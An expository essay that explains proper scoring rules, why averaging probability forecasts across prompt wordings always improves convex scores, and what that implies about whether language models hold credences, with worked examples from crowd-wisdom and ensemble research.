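# Why averaging improves the score of any noisy probabilistic predictor, and what that says about credences in language models

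## Probability forecasts, their scores and the question about credence

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event, such as 0.8 for rain tomorrow. Meteorologists, economists and bookmakers issue such forecasts, and in recent years so have large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained to predict text. When several forecasts of one event disagree, people often take the average, which tends to score better than the forecasts that went into it. A single language model also gives different probabilities when it is asked the same question in different wordings, and their average is usually a better forecast than the answer to a typical wording. It is less clear whether this improvement is a sign that the model has beliefs of a definite strength. The answer depends partly on how people score forecasts.

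### How a score grades a forecast

One outcome cannot prove a forecast of 0.8 right or wrong, since a 0.8 chance of rain still allows a dry day. People can instead assign a penalty to each forecast and compare the average penalty over many days. A scoring rule, or score, is a formula that computes the penalty from the forecast and the outcome. Some authors reverse the sign and award points, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, but most recent work treats the score as a loss, so lower is better. Every score below follows that convention.

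The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.

The log score, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If it rains, the forecast of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8, about 0.22. If it stays dry, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of only 0.2, and the score is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. Machine-learning papers usually call this score the negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

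| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The two rules differ most in the bottom row. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the log penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. The top row gives a baseline that any serious forecaster ought to beat. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can make a constant forecast of 0.5, the same probability for every question, and receive a penalty of 0.25 per question under the Brier score and 0.69 under the log score.

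Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she actually holds. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports x. Her penalty will be (1 − x)² with probability 0.7 and x² with probability 0.3, according to her own belief. Her expected penalty is therefore (x − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is smallest when x is 0.7.

Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference |p − y| as an example of an improper score. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 if she honestly reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A score is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score, as it is for the Brier and log scores. The number of wrong yes-or-no calls is proper but not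 strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 score the same.

Properness concerns the incentives of a forecaster who already has a probability in mind. The scoring formula can be applied to a number from any source, whether a meteorologist's judgment or a spin of a roulette wheel, so a good score does not by itself prove that anyone believed the forecast.

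Calibration is a separate standard for judging forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events to which she gives 0.8 happen. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group forecasts of similar size into bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts fall in a bin with an average of 0.9, and 42 of those events happen. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average of 0.3, and 12 of those events happen. The gap is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

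A forecaster can have a low ECE while knowing nothing about individual cases. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who repeats 0.3 every morning has an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The Brier and log scores penalize this, because they reward forecasts both for matching the frequencies and for moving away from the overall rate when there is good reason to.

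### How researchers read a probability from a language model

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities are about text, so researchers who want a forecast about the world word the prompt (the input text) to make the next token amount to an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use a prompt that states that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and asks "True or False?" If the model gives the token "True" a probability of 75%, the researcher records 0.75 as the forecast.

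In practice some of the probability goes to tokens that answer neither way, and researchers often discard that part. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, worked with models that take images as well as text and had them label each input U for unsafe or S for safe. They kept only the logits of these two letters, ℓ(U) and ℓ(S), and computed

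p(U) = exp(ℓ(U)) / (exp(ℓ(U)) + exp(ℓ(S))).

For instance, logits of 2 for U and 1 for S give a probability of 0.73 that the input is unsafe. The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits.

The other common method is to ask the model for a probability or percentage. If it writes "75%", the researcher takes that number at face value as the model's confidence. This works even for commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available to outsiders. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, they take its confidence in that answer to be about 0.95.

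All of these readings depend on the prompt, including parts of it that have no bearing on the question. For example, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took trivia answers that two models had already given and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Then they reworded the question, asking in one version for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and in another for the probability of being *incorrect*, which they subtracted from one. A person who is 80% sure of an answer should say 80 to the first version and 20% to the second, and the two replies would agree after the subtraction.

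When the wording changed, the models' stated confidence in the same answer moved by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and the version. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8, which would matter to anyone who accepts answers above that threshold and checks those below it. The study used only 99 questions per model, and the researchers could not turn off random word selection in one of the two models, so some of that model's movement may have nothing to do with wording.

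Token probabilities can move much further. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability score of the answers' tokens was 0.149 after a bare question, but 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The comparison somewhat favors the second prompt, because the models had produced the answers under it, and an answer tends to be more probable under the prompt that produced it. Even so, the two figures would give readers very different ideas of how sure the models were. Weng and colleagues also found that the probability image-and-text models gave for a single input varied considerably across 15 wordings of one task.

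Some measurements show more consistency across wordings. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two equivalent requests for a confidence score on 100 queries and finds correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. These correlations suggest that a model ranks its answers in a similar order under both wordings. They are weaker evidence that the scores themselves agree, since a wording that added 0.1 to every score would not change the correlation.

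### Prompt ensembles

If the wording of a question changes the probability a model gives, and there is no reason to prefer one wording, an obvious response is to average the model's probabilities across several wordings. This average is called a prompt ensemble. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies this method to robots that follow written instructions. A second language model rewrites the instruction, for example changing "pick up the coffee cup" to "grab the mug". The robot's model then gives a confidence for each version, and the mean is the final estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed. The robot still acts on the original instruction.

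Zollo and Zemel expect this to work because they regard the choice of words as irrelevant to whether the robot can pick up the cup. They treat the variation that wording causes as noise and expect averaging to cancel it, much as a surveyor measures a field several times and trusts the mean more than any one reading.

The technique was already in use with ordinary language models. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, proposed it as a remedy for overconfidence, which they found especially common in models further trained to follow instructions. Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared the output of three models across many prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, and got better calibrated confidence estimates than the answer's probability under a single prompt gave.

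### Credences and the puzzle

We can speak of errors in the surveyor's readings because the field has a true length. For the comparison to hold, a model's varying answers must also be readings of something. The two candidates are the true state of the world and a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is fairly sure of rain might have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain.

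A credence attaches to a proposition, however the proposition is worded. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate prompts produce separate estimators of quantities that belong to the same space of possibilities. Credences that obey the laws of probability must also be consistent with one another, and the numbers that models write often are not. In an especially bad case from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a share's next-day return falling in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to its falling in either, although the two sum to 0.7833. Andrews and Sarkar call this a defect of the responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Keeling and Street go further and doubt that present methods would track a model's credences even if it had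 them.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers the most developed way to connect scattered answers with one belief. It treats belief as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from its effects because they can't observe it directly. For each case, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, it posits a single number z between 0 and 1. Every response the model gives to that case, whether a written probability or a decision to order a test, depends on z plus some randomness of its own. In the paper's equations, the mean of the written probabilities is z. A latent credence is a number of this kind, a single credence that explains a model's varying answers.

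If a model had a latent credence of 0.7 and four wordings of a question produced answers of 0.9, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65, the average would be exactly 0.7. Real cases would be messier, but the average of many answers should come close to the latent credence as long as the wordings err in both directions and do not all share the same bias. On this assumption, a prompt ensemble reveals what the model believed as well as improving the forecast, and the better score looks like confirmation that the model had that belief.

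However, averaging would improve the score even if the forecasts expressed no beliefs. Suppose a random number generator produces two forecasts of rain, 0.9 and 0.3. If it rains, their Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while the mean forecast of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.16. If it stays dry, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, while the mean forecast has a penalty of 0.36. Averaging lowers the penalty by 0.09 in either case, though the generator has no beliefs about the weather. Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards, guarantees that the mean of any set of forecasts of the same event has a Brier or log penalty no greater than the average of their individual penalties.

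One view of prompt ensembles is that their better score cannot be evidence of a credence, because averaging would improve the score with or without one. The opposing view is that a model's answers to different wordings are noisy readings of a real credence, and that their average scores better because it recovers that credence.

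## Why the average forecast must beat the average member

Jensen's inequality takes only a few lines to prove, and a little more algebra gives the exact size of the gain from averaging. The gain is relative to the average member's score, which is the mean score of the separate forecasts. This is also the expected score of a forecast picked at random.

Suppose a language model answers four wordings of one question with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The prompt ensemble's forecast is their mean, 0.6.

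### Jensen's inequality

A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Take two forecasts a and b, and a weight t between 0 and 1. The mixture ta + (1 − t)b lies somewhere between a and b, and the straight line above it has a height of tL(a) + (1 − t)L(b), where L is the loss. So convexity means that

L(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ tL(a) + (1 − t)L(b).

When t is one half, this is Jensen's inequality for two forecasts: the loss of their average is no greater than the average of their losses.

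Both scores are convex, meaning that their slopes increase with p. The Brier score (p − y)² has a slope of 2(p − y), which increases with p. The log score is −ln p if the event happens, with a slope of −1/p, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, with a slope of 1/(1 − p). Both of these slopes also increase with p.

To get from two forecasts to many, add them one at a time. The mean of three forecasts is two thirds of the mean of the first two, plus one third of the last. By the inequality above with t = 2/3, its loss is at most two thirds of the loss of the first mean plus one third of the last forecast's loss. The loss of the first mean is itself at most the average of the first two losses, so each of the three losses ends up with a weight of one third. The same step leads from three forecasts to four, and on to any number K. Write pᵢ for each of the K forecasts, p̄ for their mean and avg[ ] for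 an average over all K. Then

L(p̄) ≤ avg[L(pᵢ)].

The table applies this to the four answers.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Average of the four losses | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.590 | 1.139 |
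| Loss of the mean, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.223 |

The last row shows the Jensen gap, the average loss of the separate forecasts minus the loss of their average. It is positive in every column. With these two scores, it can be zero only if all the forecasts are equal (or, under the log score, if the losses are infinite).

The proof holds whether or not the event happens. It also holds for each question, and therefore for the average over any set of questions. It makes no assumption about where the forecasts came from or whether they are independent. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, add the weaker corollary that the average forecast never does worse than the worst member.

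Economists have used the inequality in the same way. In *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism*, Manski (2010) considers people who would each choose a different action under uncertainty. If payoffs are concave in the action, the group earns more in total when everyone takes the mean of those actions, whatever the state of nature.

### The ambiguity decomposition

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) explains why the Brier gain is exactly 0.05 in both columns, which Jensen's inequality does not. For a group of neural networks, the paper gives an exact expression for the difference between the error of their averaged output and the average error of the individual networks.

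Start with the error of one forecast and split it at the mean:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y).

Square both sides:

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)².

Average over the K forecasts. The factor (p̄ − y) is the same for all of them, so it can stand outside the average:

avg[(pᵢ − y)²] = avg[(pᵢ − p̄)²] + 2(p̄ − y) × avg[pᵢ − p̄] + (p̄ − y)².

Deviations from a mean always average to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what is left gives the ambiguity decomposition:

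(p̄ − y)² = avg[(pᵢ − y)²] − avg[(pᵢ − p̄)²].

The loss of the average forecast equals the average loss minus the variance of the forecasts. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) gives the same proof with unequal weights. The result holds as long as the weights are not negative and sum to one.

The four answers lie 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 away from their mean. The squares of these distances are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and their average is 0.05, which is the gain in the table.

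Krogh and Vedelsby call the variance term the ambiguity, and later writers often call it diversity. It does not contain the outcome y, so a researcher can calculate the Brier gain over the average member before anyone knows the outcome, and even for questions that nobody will ever settle.

The left-hand side of the decomposition is a square and cannot be negative, so the average loss can never be smaller than the variance. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. Where their networks' outputs varied widely, the average error had to be large, so they searched 800 random inputs for the one with the most variation and added it to the training data. The networks learned a test function better this way than from examples picked at random.

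Agreement gives no such assurance. As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a million identical networks contain no more information than one. If all four wordings had produced 0.9, the variance would be zero, but the ensemble's squared error would still be 0.81 if the event did not happen.

### How the gain grows with the number of prompts

Each extra prompt wording requires another run of the model, so it is useful to know how much of the gain a smaller ensemble would keep. For the Brier score, we can calculate this exactly, averaged over all the ways of choosing m prompts from a pool of K.

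The gain from any group of prompts is the variance of its forecasts. This variance also equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs of forecasts, divided by the square of the number of forecasts. The four answers form six pairs, with differences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The squares sum to 0.80, and dividing by 16 gives 0.05 again.

Now choose m prompts at random from the pool. The choice includes both members of a given pair with probability m(m − 1)/(K(K − 1)), and this probability is the same for every pair. The squared differences over the whole pool sum to K²V, where V is the pool's variance. The chosen group therefore has an expected variance of

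(1/m²) × m(m − 1)/(K(K − 1)) × K²V = V × K(m − 1)/(m(K − 1)).

Each prompt is equally likely to enter the group, so the average member's expected loss is the same for the group as for the pool. The full pool gains V, which means that groups of m recover, on average, a share of

K(m − 1)/(m(K − 1)).

The share of the possible gain depends only on the size of the group and the size of the pool, not on the forecasts. With a pool of 15 prompts, the share is 71% for groups of three, 86% for groups of five and 92% for groups of seven. With an unlimited pool, the share for groups of m would be (m − 1)/m, so two prompts would give half of the possible gain and five would give 80%.

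The formula is easy to check on the four answers. If the event happens, the six possible pairs have means of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and their Brier losses average 0.177. That is 0.033 below the average member's 0.21, or two thirds of the full gain of 0.05. The formula gives the same fraction, 4 × 1/(2 × 3) = 2/3.

The log score has no universal share of this kind, but the pattern is similar. In the example, pairs recover 69% of the full log-score gain if the event happens and 74% if it does not. Weng and colleagues, who had 15 wordings of their safety-labelling task, report that groups of three typically recovered most of the log-score improvement that all 15 achieved. The formula's 71% is not an exact prediction of their result, since they used a different score and took medians over groups. Still, arithmetic alone would suggest roughly such a result, whether or not the model had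 a credence.

Mattei and Garreau prove more generally that, under any convex loss, dropping one member at random cannot help on average. The result goes back to work by Marshall and Proschan in 1965. It follows from Jensen's inequality, because the mean of K forecasts is also the mean of the K averages that leave one forecast out. In the example, leaving out one answer at a time gives 0.5, 0.567, 0.633 and 0.7. If the event happens, the average Brier loss of these four is 0.166, slightly worse than 0.16 for the full ensemble. Dropping the 0.3 would have improved the forecast, but only someone who knew the outcome could have known to drop it.

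Mattei and Garreau illustrate this with a small network that labels images of skin lesions as melanoma or a benign growth. They randomly switched off parts of the network to get many different predictions for each image. As they averaged more of these predictions, the log loss kept falling, even for images where the average settled on the wrong diagnosis.

The steady improvement depends on treating the members as interchangeable. Mattei and Garreau give a counterexample with two independent forecasts from the same source and a third that copies the first. Adding the copy makes the ensemble worse on average. Under the Brier score, if each forecast has variance V around its expected value, the mean of the first two has variance V/2, and adding the copy raises this to 5V/9 because the first forecast then counts twice. A paraphrased prompt that always draws the same answer as an existing prompt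 would have the same effect.

### The log score and the geometric mean

Under the log score, the gain in the example is nearly three times as large if the event does not happen. The reason is easiest to see with the geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product of K numbers. The average log loss is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to what happened. The log loss of the ensemble is minus the logarithm of their ordinary mean. The gain is therefore

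ln(ordinary mean / geometric mean).

The four answers' probabilities that the event happens have an ordinary mean of 0.6 and a geometric mean of 0.554, so if it happens, the gain from averaging is ln(0.6/0.554), or 0.079. Their probabilities that it doesn't happen have an ordinary mean of 0.4 and a geometric mean of 0.320, so if it doesn't happen, the gain is ln(0.4/0.320), or 0.223. The spread around the mean is the same in both cases, but the second gain is larger because the log curve bends more sharply at low probabilities.

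With the normalised geometric mean, the gain is again the same whether or not the event happens. Dividing the two geometric means, 0.554 and 0.320, by their sum makes them add up to one and gives a forecast of 0.634. Its log loss is 0.456 if the event happens and 1.005 if it does not, in both cases 0.134 below the average member's.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive this as one case of a general decomposition. It covers losses known as Bregman divergences. Draw a convex curve φ and the tangent line that touches it at the forecast q. The loss is the height of the curve above that line at the outcome y:

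B(y, q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q),

where φ′ is the slope of the curve. Choosing φ(q) = q² gives the Brier score. Choosing φ(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives the log score.

Let c be any forecast that replaces the K separate ones. Writing out the divergences and cancelling terms gives

avg[B(y, pᵢ)] − B(y, c) = avg[B(c, pᵢ)] + (φ′(c) − avg[φ′(pᵢ)]) × (y − c).

The left-hand side is the gain. The first term on the right measures how far the members lie from c and does not depend on the outcome, so it generalises the variance. The second term depends on the outcome, and is zero for both outcomes only if the slope at c equals the average slope at the members.

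For the Brier score, the slope at q is 2q, so c must be the ordinary mean. For the log score, the slope is ln(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds, so c must be the forecast whose log odds are the average of the members' log odds. In the example, the members' odds are 9, 7/3, 1 and 3/7. Their geometric mean is the fourth root of 9, or about 1.732, which gives c a probability of 0.634.

If a researcher uses the ordinary mean with the log score, the second term remains. In the example, the first term is then 0.137, and the second is −0.058 if the event happens and +0.086 if it does not. The totals are 0.079 and 0.223, as before. Wood and colleagues prove that the ordinary mean's gain under the log score is never negative, as Jensen's inequality requires. They do not call this gain diversity, because it depends on the outcome as well as on how much the members disagree.

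Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, derive the same pairing of scores and averages differently. They imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and hires experts. A client pays her according to a score, and she pays the experts by the same score in proportion to their weights, so her profit is the gain over the average expert. If she reports the average that matches the score, she earns the same profit whatever happens, and no other forecast has a better worst case. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.6 earns her 0.05 either way, whereas with a report of 0.7 she would earn 0.12 if the event happened and lose 0.08 if it did not. Under the log score, a report of 0.634 earns her 0.134 either way, while a report of 0.6 could earn her as little as 0.079.

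A forecast of 0.634 has a lower log loss than 0.6 if the event happens and a higher one if it does not, so neither is better in both cases. The geometric mean is not guaranteed to beat the average member under the Brier score. For forecasts of 0.99 and 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.909, and if the event does not happen, its Brier loss is 0.826, compared with 0.615 for the average member. The ordinary mean has a guaranteed gain over the average member under both scores, but the size of that gain is independent of the outcome only under the Brier score.

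For other smooth losses, Audhkhasi and colleagues give an approximate decomposition for the ordinary mean. The approximation can be poor when several members are far from the true value.

### Crowds, and the mistake of maximising diversity

Nothing in the derivation of the ambiguity decomposition requires y to be 0 or 1, or the forecasts to be probabilities. It works equally well for guesses of a weight or a length. The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, presents it in this form as the diversity prediction theorem:

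crowd error = average error − diversity.

Crowd error is the squared error of the mean guess, average error is the mean squared error of the individual guesses, and diversity is their variance. Replacing the outcome y with the true weight or length turns one formula into the other. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the formula is also a version of Pythagoras's theorem, with the average error as the square of the hypotenuse.

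Page's best-known example is a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the mean was off by less than one. The theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error could not exceed 2,956.0. The error was as small as 0.6 because guesses that were too high almost exactly balanced those that were too low.

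Page also uses the formula to explain a result from the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. One team's best single model improved on Netflix's own system by 6.8%, and a combination of the team's models improved on it by 8.4%. The theorem explains why a combination beats the average model, but it isn't enough to explain why this one also beat the best model.

Increasing diversity doesn't always reduce the crowd's error, even though diversity is subtracted from the average error. The same guesses determine both quantities, so a change that increases the diversity will usually change the average error too. Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page said that a large crowd error requires a large average error and a small diversity. It does require a large average error, but not a small diversity.

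Suppose the four answers had been 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is still 0.6, but the variance doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. If the event happens, the members' average Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.26, while the ensemble's loss stays at 0.16. The gain over the average member doubles even though the forecast is the same. A prompt ensemble can therefore show a large gain simply because odd wordings led the model to give bad answers.

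Extra spread can also increase the ensemble's loss. If the wording that produced 0.7 had produced 0.1, the variance would have risen to 0.0875 and the mean would have fallen to 0.45. The ensemble's loss if the event happens would then be 0.30, nearly double what it was. In Romaniega's more extreme example with two guessers, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while the squared error of their mean grows more than fortyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

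Romaniega overstates the opposite case, though, by claiming that an increase in diversity can never lower the average error. If two prompts both give 0.5 and the event happens, the average loss is 0.25. If one of them gives 0.9 instead, the variance rises from 0 to 0.04, yet the average loss falls to 0.13 and the ensemble's loss to 0.09. The algebra shows only that the average error cannot be smaller than the diversity, so a very large diversity forces a large average error. Page similarly warns in *The Diversity Bonus* against choosing the most diverse group for its own sake, because such a group must have a high average error.

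Greater diversity lowers the average forecast's error if the members' average error does not rise with it. Krogh and Vedelsby included this condition in 1994. They tried to increase the disagreement among five networks by withholding different training examples from each, which also left them all with less training data. In the experiment they report, withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave the ensemble about the same error as withholding none. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

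When Wood and colleagues averaged more and more decision trees of the same type to predict house prices, the quality of the individual trees stayed constant, and all of the improvement came from greater diversity. When they compared networks of two sizes on images of handwritten digits, the smaller networks' predictions differed more from one another, but their ensemble was worse because each network was a worse predictor.

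In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) looked for a link between the diversity of people's guesses and the crowd's error. They asked students at the University of São Paulo to estimate three quantities.

| Task | Students | True value | Mean guess | Error of the mean | Students whom the mean beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
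| Length of a paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Pages in a book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

The same 139 students judged the strip almost perfectly and the book badly. In all three tasks, the mean guess necessarily had a smaller squared error than the average student, but its accuracy depended on the students' shared tendency to guess too low.

Nobre and Fontanari drew 10,000 artificial crowds at random from the guesses, with 10, 20, 40 or 60 members each. Diversity and crowd error did not show the strong negative correlation expected if diverse crowds were more accurate. For the candies, the correlations were between −0.005 and 0.07. For the paper strip, they ranged from 0.28 in crowds of 10, where the more diverse crowds did slightly worse, to −0.11 in crowds of 60. Results for the book were similar to those for the candies.

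Nobre and Fontanari's discussion makes clear that they object only to a common interpretation of the diversity prediction theorem, although their abstract describes this as a disagreement with the theorem itself. The theorem is an identity, so no experiment can contradict it. Their evidence against the common interpretation is limited, because all the artificial crowds for a task came from one set of guesses by science and engineering students. The experiments cannot show what would happen if someone recruited people with different knowledge, whose errors might be in the opposite direction.

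## What the guarantee does not cover

Jensen's inequality guarantees only that, under a convex loss, the average forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average. It does not guarantee that an ensemble of prompts will answer more questions correctly, be better calibrated or beat the best single prompt, though people who test such ensembles often report these measures too. If the loss is not convex, averaging can make the score worse.

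### Proper scores that are not convex

A score can be convex without being proper, like the absolute difference |p − y|, or proper without being convex. Mattei and Garreau name the spherical score as the notable example of the latter. It is easiest to read as a reward, so higher is better until the end of this discussion of it. A forecast p earns

p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens, and (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not.

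| Forecast | Reward, event happens | Reward, event does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.316 | 0.949 |
| Average of the two rewards | 0.184 | 0.974 |
| Reward of the mean, 0.15 | 0.174 | 0.985 |

Under the spherical score, if two forecasts are 0.05 and 0.25 and the event happens, their mean of 0.15 scores lower than the two forecasts do on average. Moving from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 0.121 to the score, while moving from 0.15 to 0.25 adds 0.142, so the midpoint gets less than half of the total gain. This happens where the score curve is convex. Mattei and Garreau calculate that the curve is convex above about 0.64 for an event that does not happen. By symmetry, it is convex below about 0.36 for an event that does.

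Properness does not rule this out, because it concerns a different curve. Neyman and Roughgarden plot an honest forecaster's expected reward against her belief p, and a score is strictly proper if that curve bends upwards everywhere. If w(p) is the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, then the reward for an event that happens rises with a slope of (1 − p) × w(p). Jensen's inequality requires this slope never to increase with p, and properness does not ensure that, because it only requires w to be positive.

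For the Brier score, w is constant, so the slope w(p)(1 − p) falls steadily as p rises. For the spherical score, w(p) is 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2), which rises from 1.16 at p = 0.05 to 2.02 at p = 0.25. This outweighs the fall in 1 − p, so the slope rises from 1.10 to 1.52.

In practice the loss is small. Averaging the two forecasts in the table worsens the score by about 0.011 if the event happens and improves it by about 0.011 if it does not. Over many such questions, averaging would hurt only if more than 51% of the events happened, although the forecasters had given them chances of 5% and 25%.

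Neyman and Roughgarden's matching averages, which exist for every continuous, strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, also restore the guarantee. For the spherical score, the matching average of 0.05 and 0.25 is 0.164. It scores 0.192 if the event happens and 0.981 if it does not, both about 0.008 more than the average score of the two forecasts.

Some philosophers use scores to measure how inaccurate a person's credences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes the philosopher James Joyce's argument for admitting only convex scores. He argued that if moving from one set of credences to another does not improve accuracy, then moving the same distance again in the same direction does not improve it either. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that this supports only a weaker kind of convexity than Joyce wanted.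 Joyce's condition also does not rule out the spherical score in the example. If the event happens, moving from 0.25 to 0.15 makes the forecast less accurate, and so does moving on to 0.05.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no calls that are right, counting a forecast above one half as a yes. The corresponding loss is 0 for a right call and 1 for a wrong one, with a jump at one half, so it is not convex. Suppose an event happens, and the forecasts from three wordings of the question are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Two of the three calls are right, but the mean forecast, 0.467, gives a wrong one. Averaging still improves the Brier loss, from a mean of 0.32 across the three forecasts to 0.284.

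The Marquis de Condorcet studied the same problem in 1785 with jurors who vote guilty or not guilty. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288. The majority is therefore right 35% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time |
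|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |

Even with the better voters, the majority does not become steadily more accurate as the group grows if the group can have an even number of members. If a tie counts as a failure, two voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 36% of the time, and four do so 48% of the time. Mattei and Garreau show that this alternation between odd and even groups eventually disappears if voters may abstain, because ties are then possible in groups of any size.

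Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of Condorcet's result for independent members drawn from one source, under some technical conditions on how the members' predictions vary. The result depends on the limiting prediction, which is the average forecast of infinitely many members. Averaging helps under a convex loss regardless of the limiting prediction. Under the classification error (one minus accuracy), a large enough ensemble keeps improving as members are added if the limiting prediction is right, and keeps getting worse if it gives the true answer the lowest probability. A similar theorem holds for smooth losses that are convex in one region and concave in another, such as the spherical score.

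If the average converges to a wrong prediction as the ensemble grows, a small ensemble can reach the right answer only through random variation, which averaging removes.

Mattei and Garreau saw this in their skin-lesion network, whose log loss fell steadily as they averaged more predictions. They tested it on 443 images and repeated the procedure 500 times. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on images where the limiting diagnosis was right and fell on the others. Accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear pattern because it mixed the two trends. They also tried the sigmoid loss, which replaces the jump at one half with a smooth S-shaped curve. This loss also improved on the first group of images and worsened on the second.

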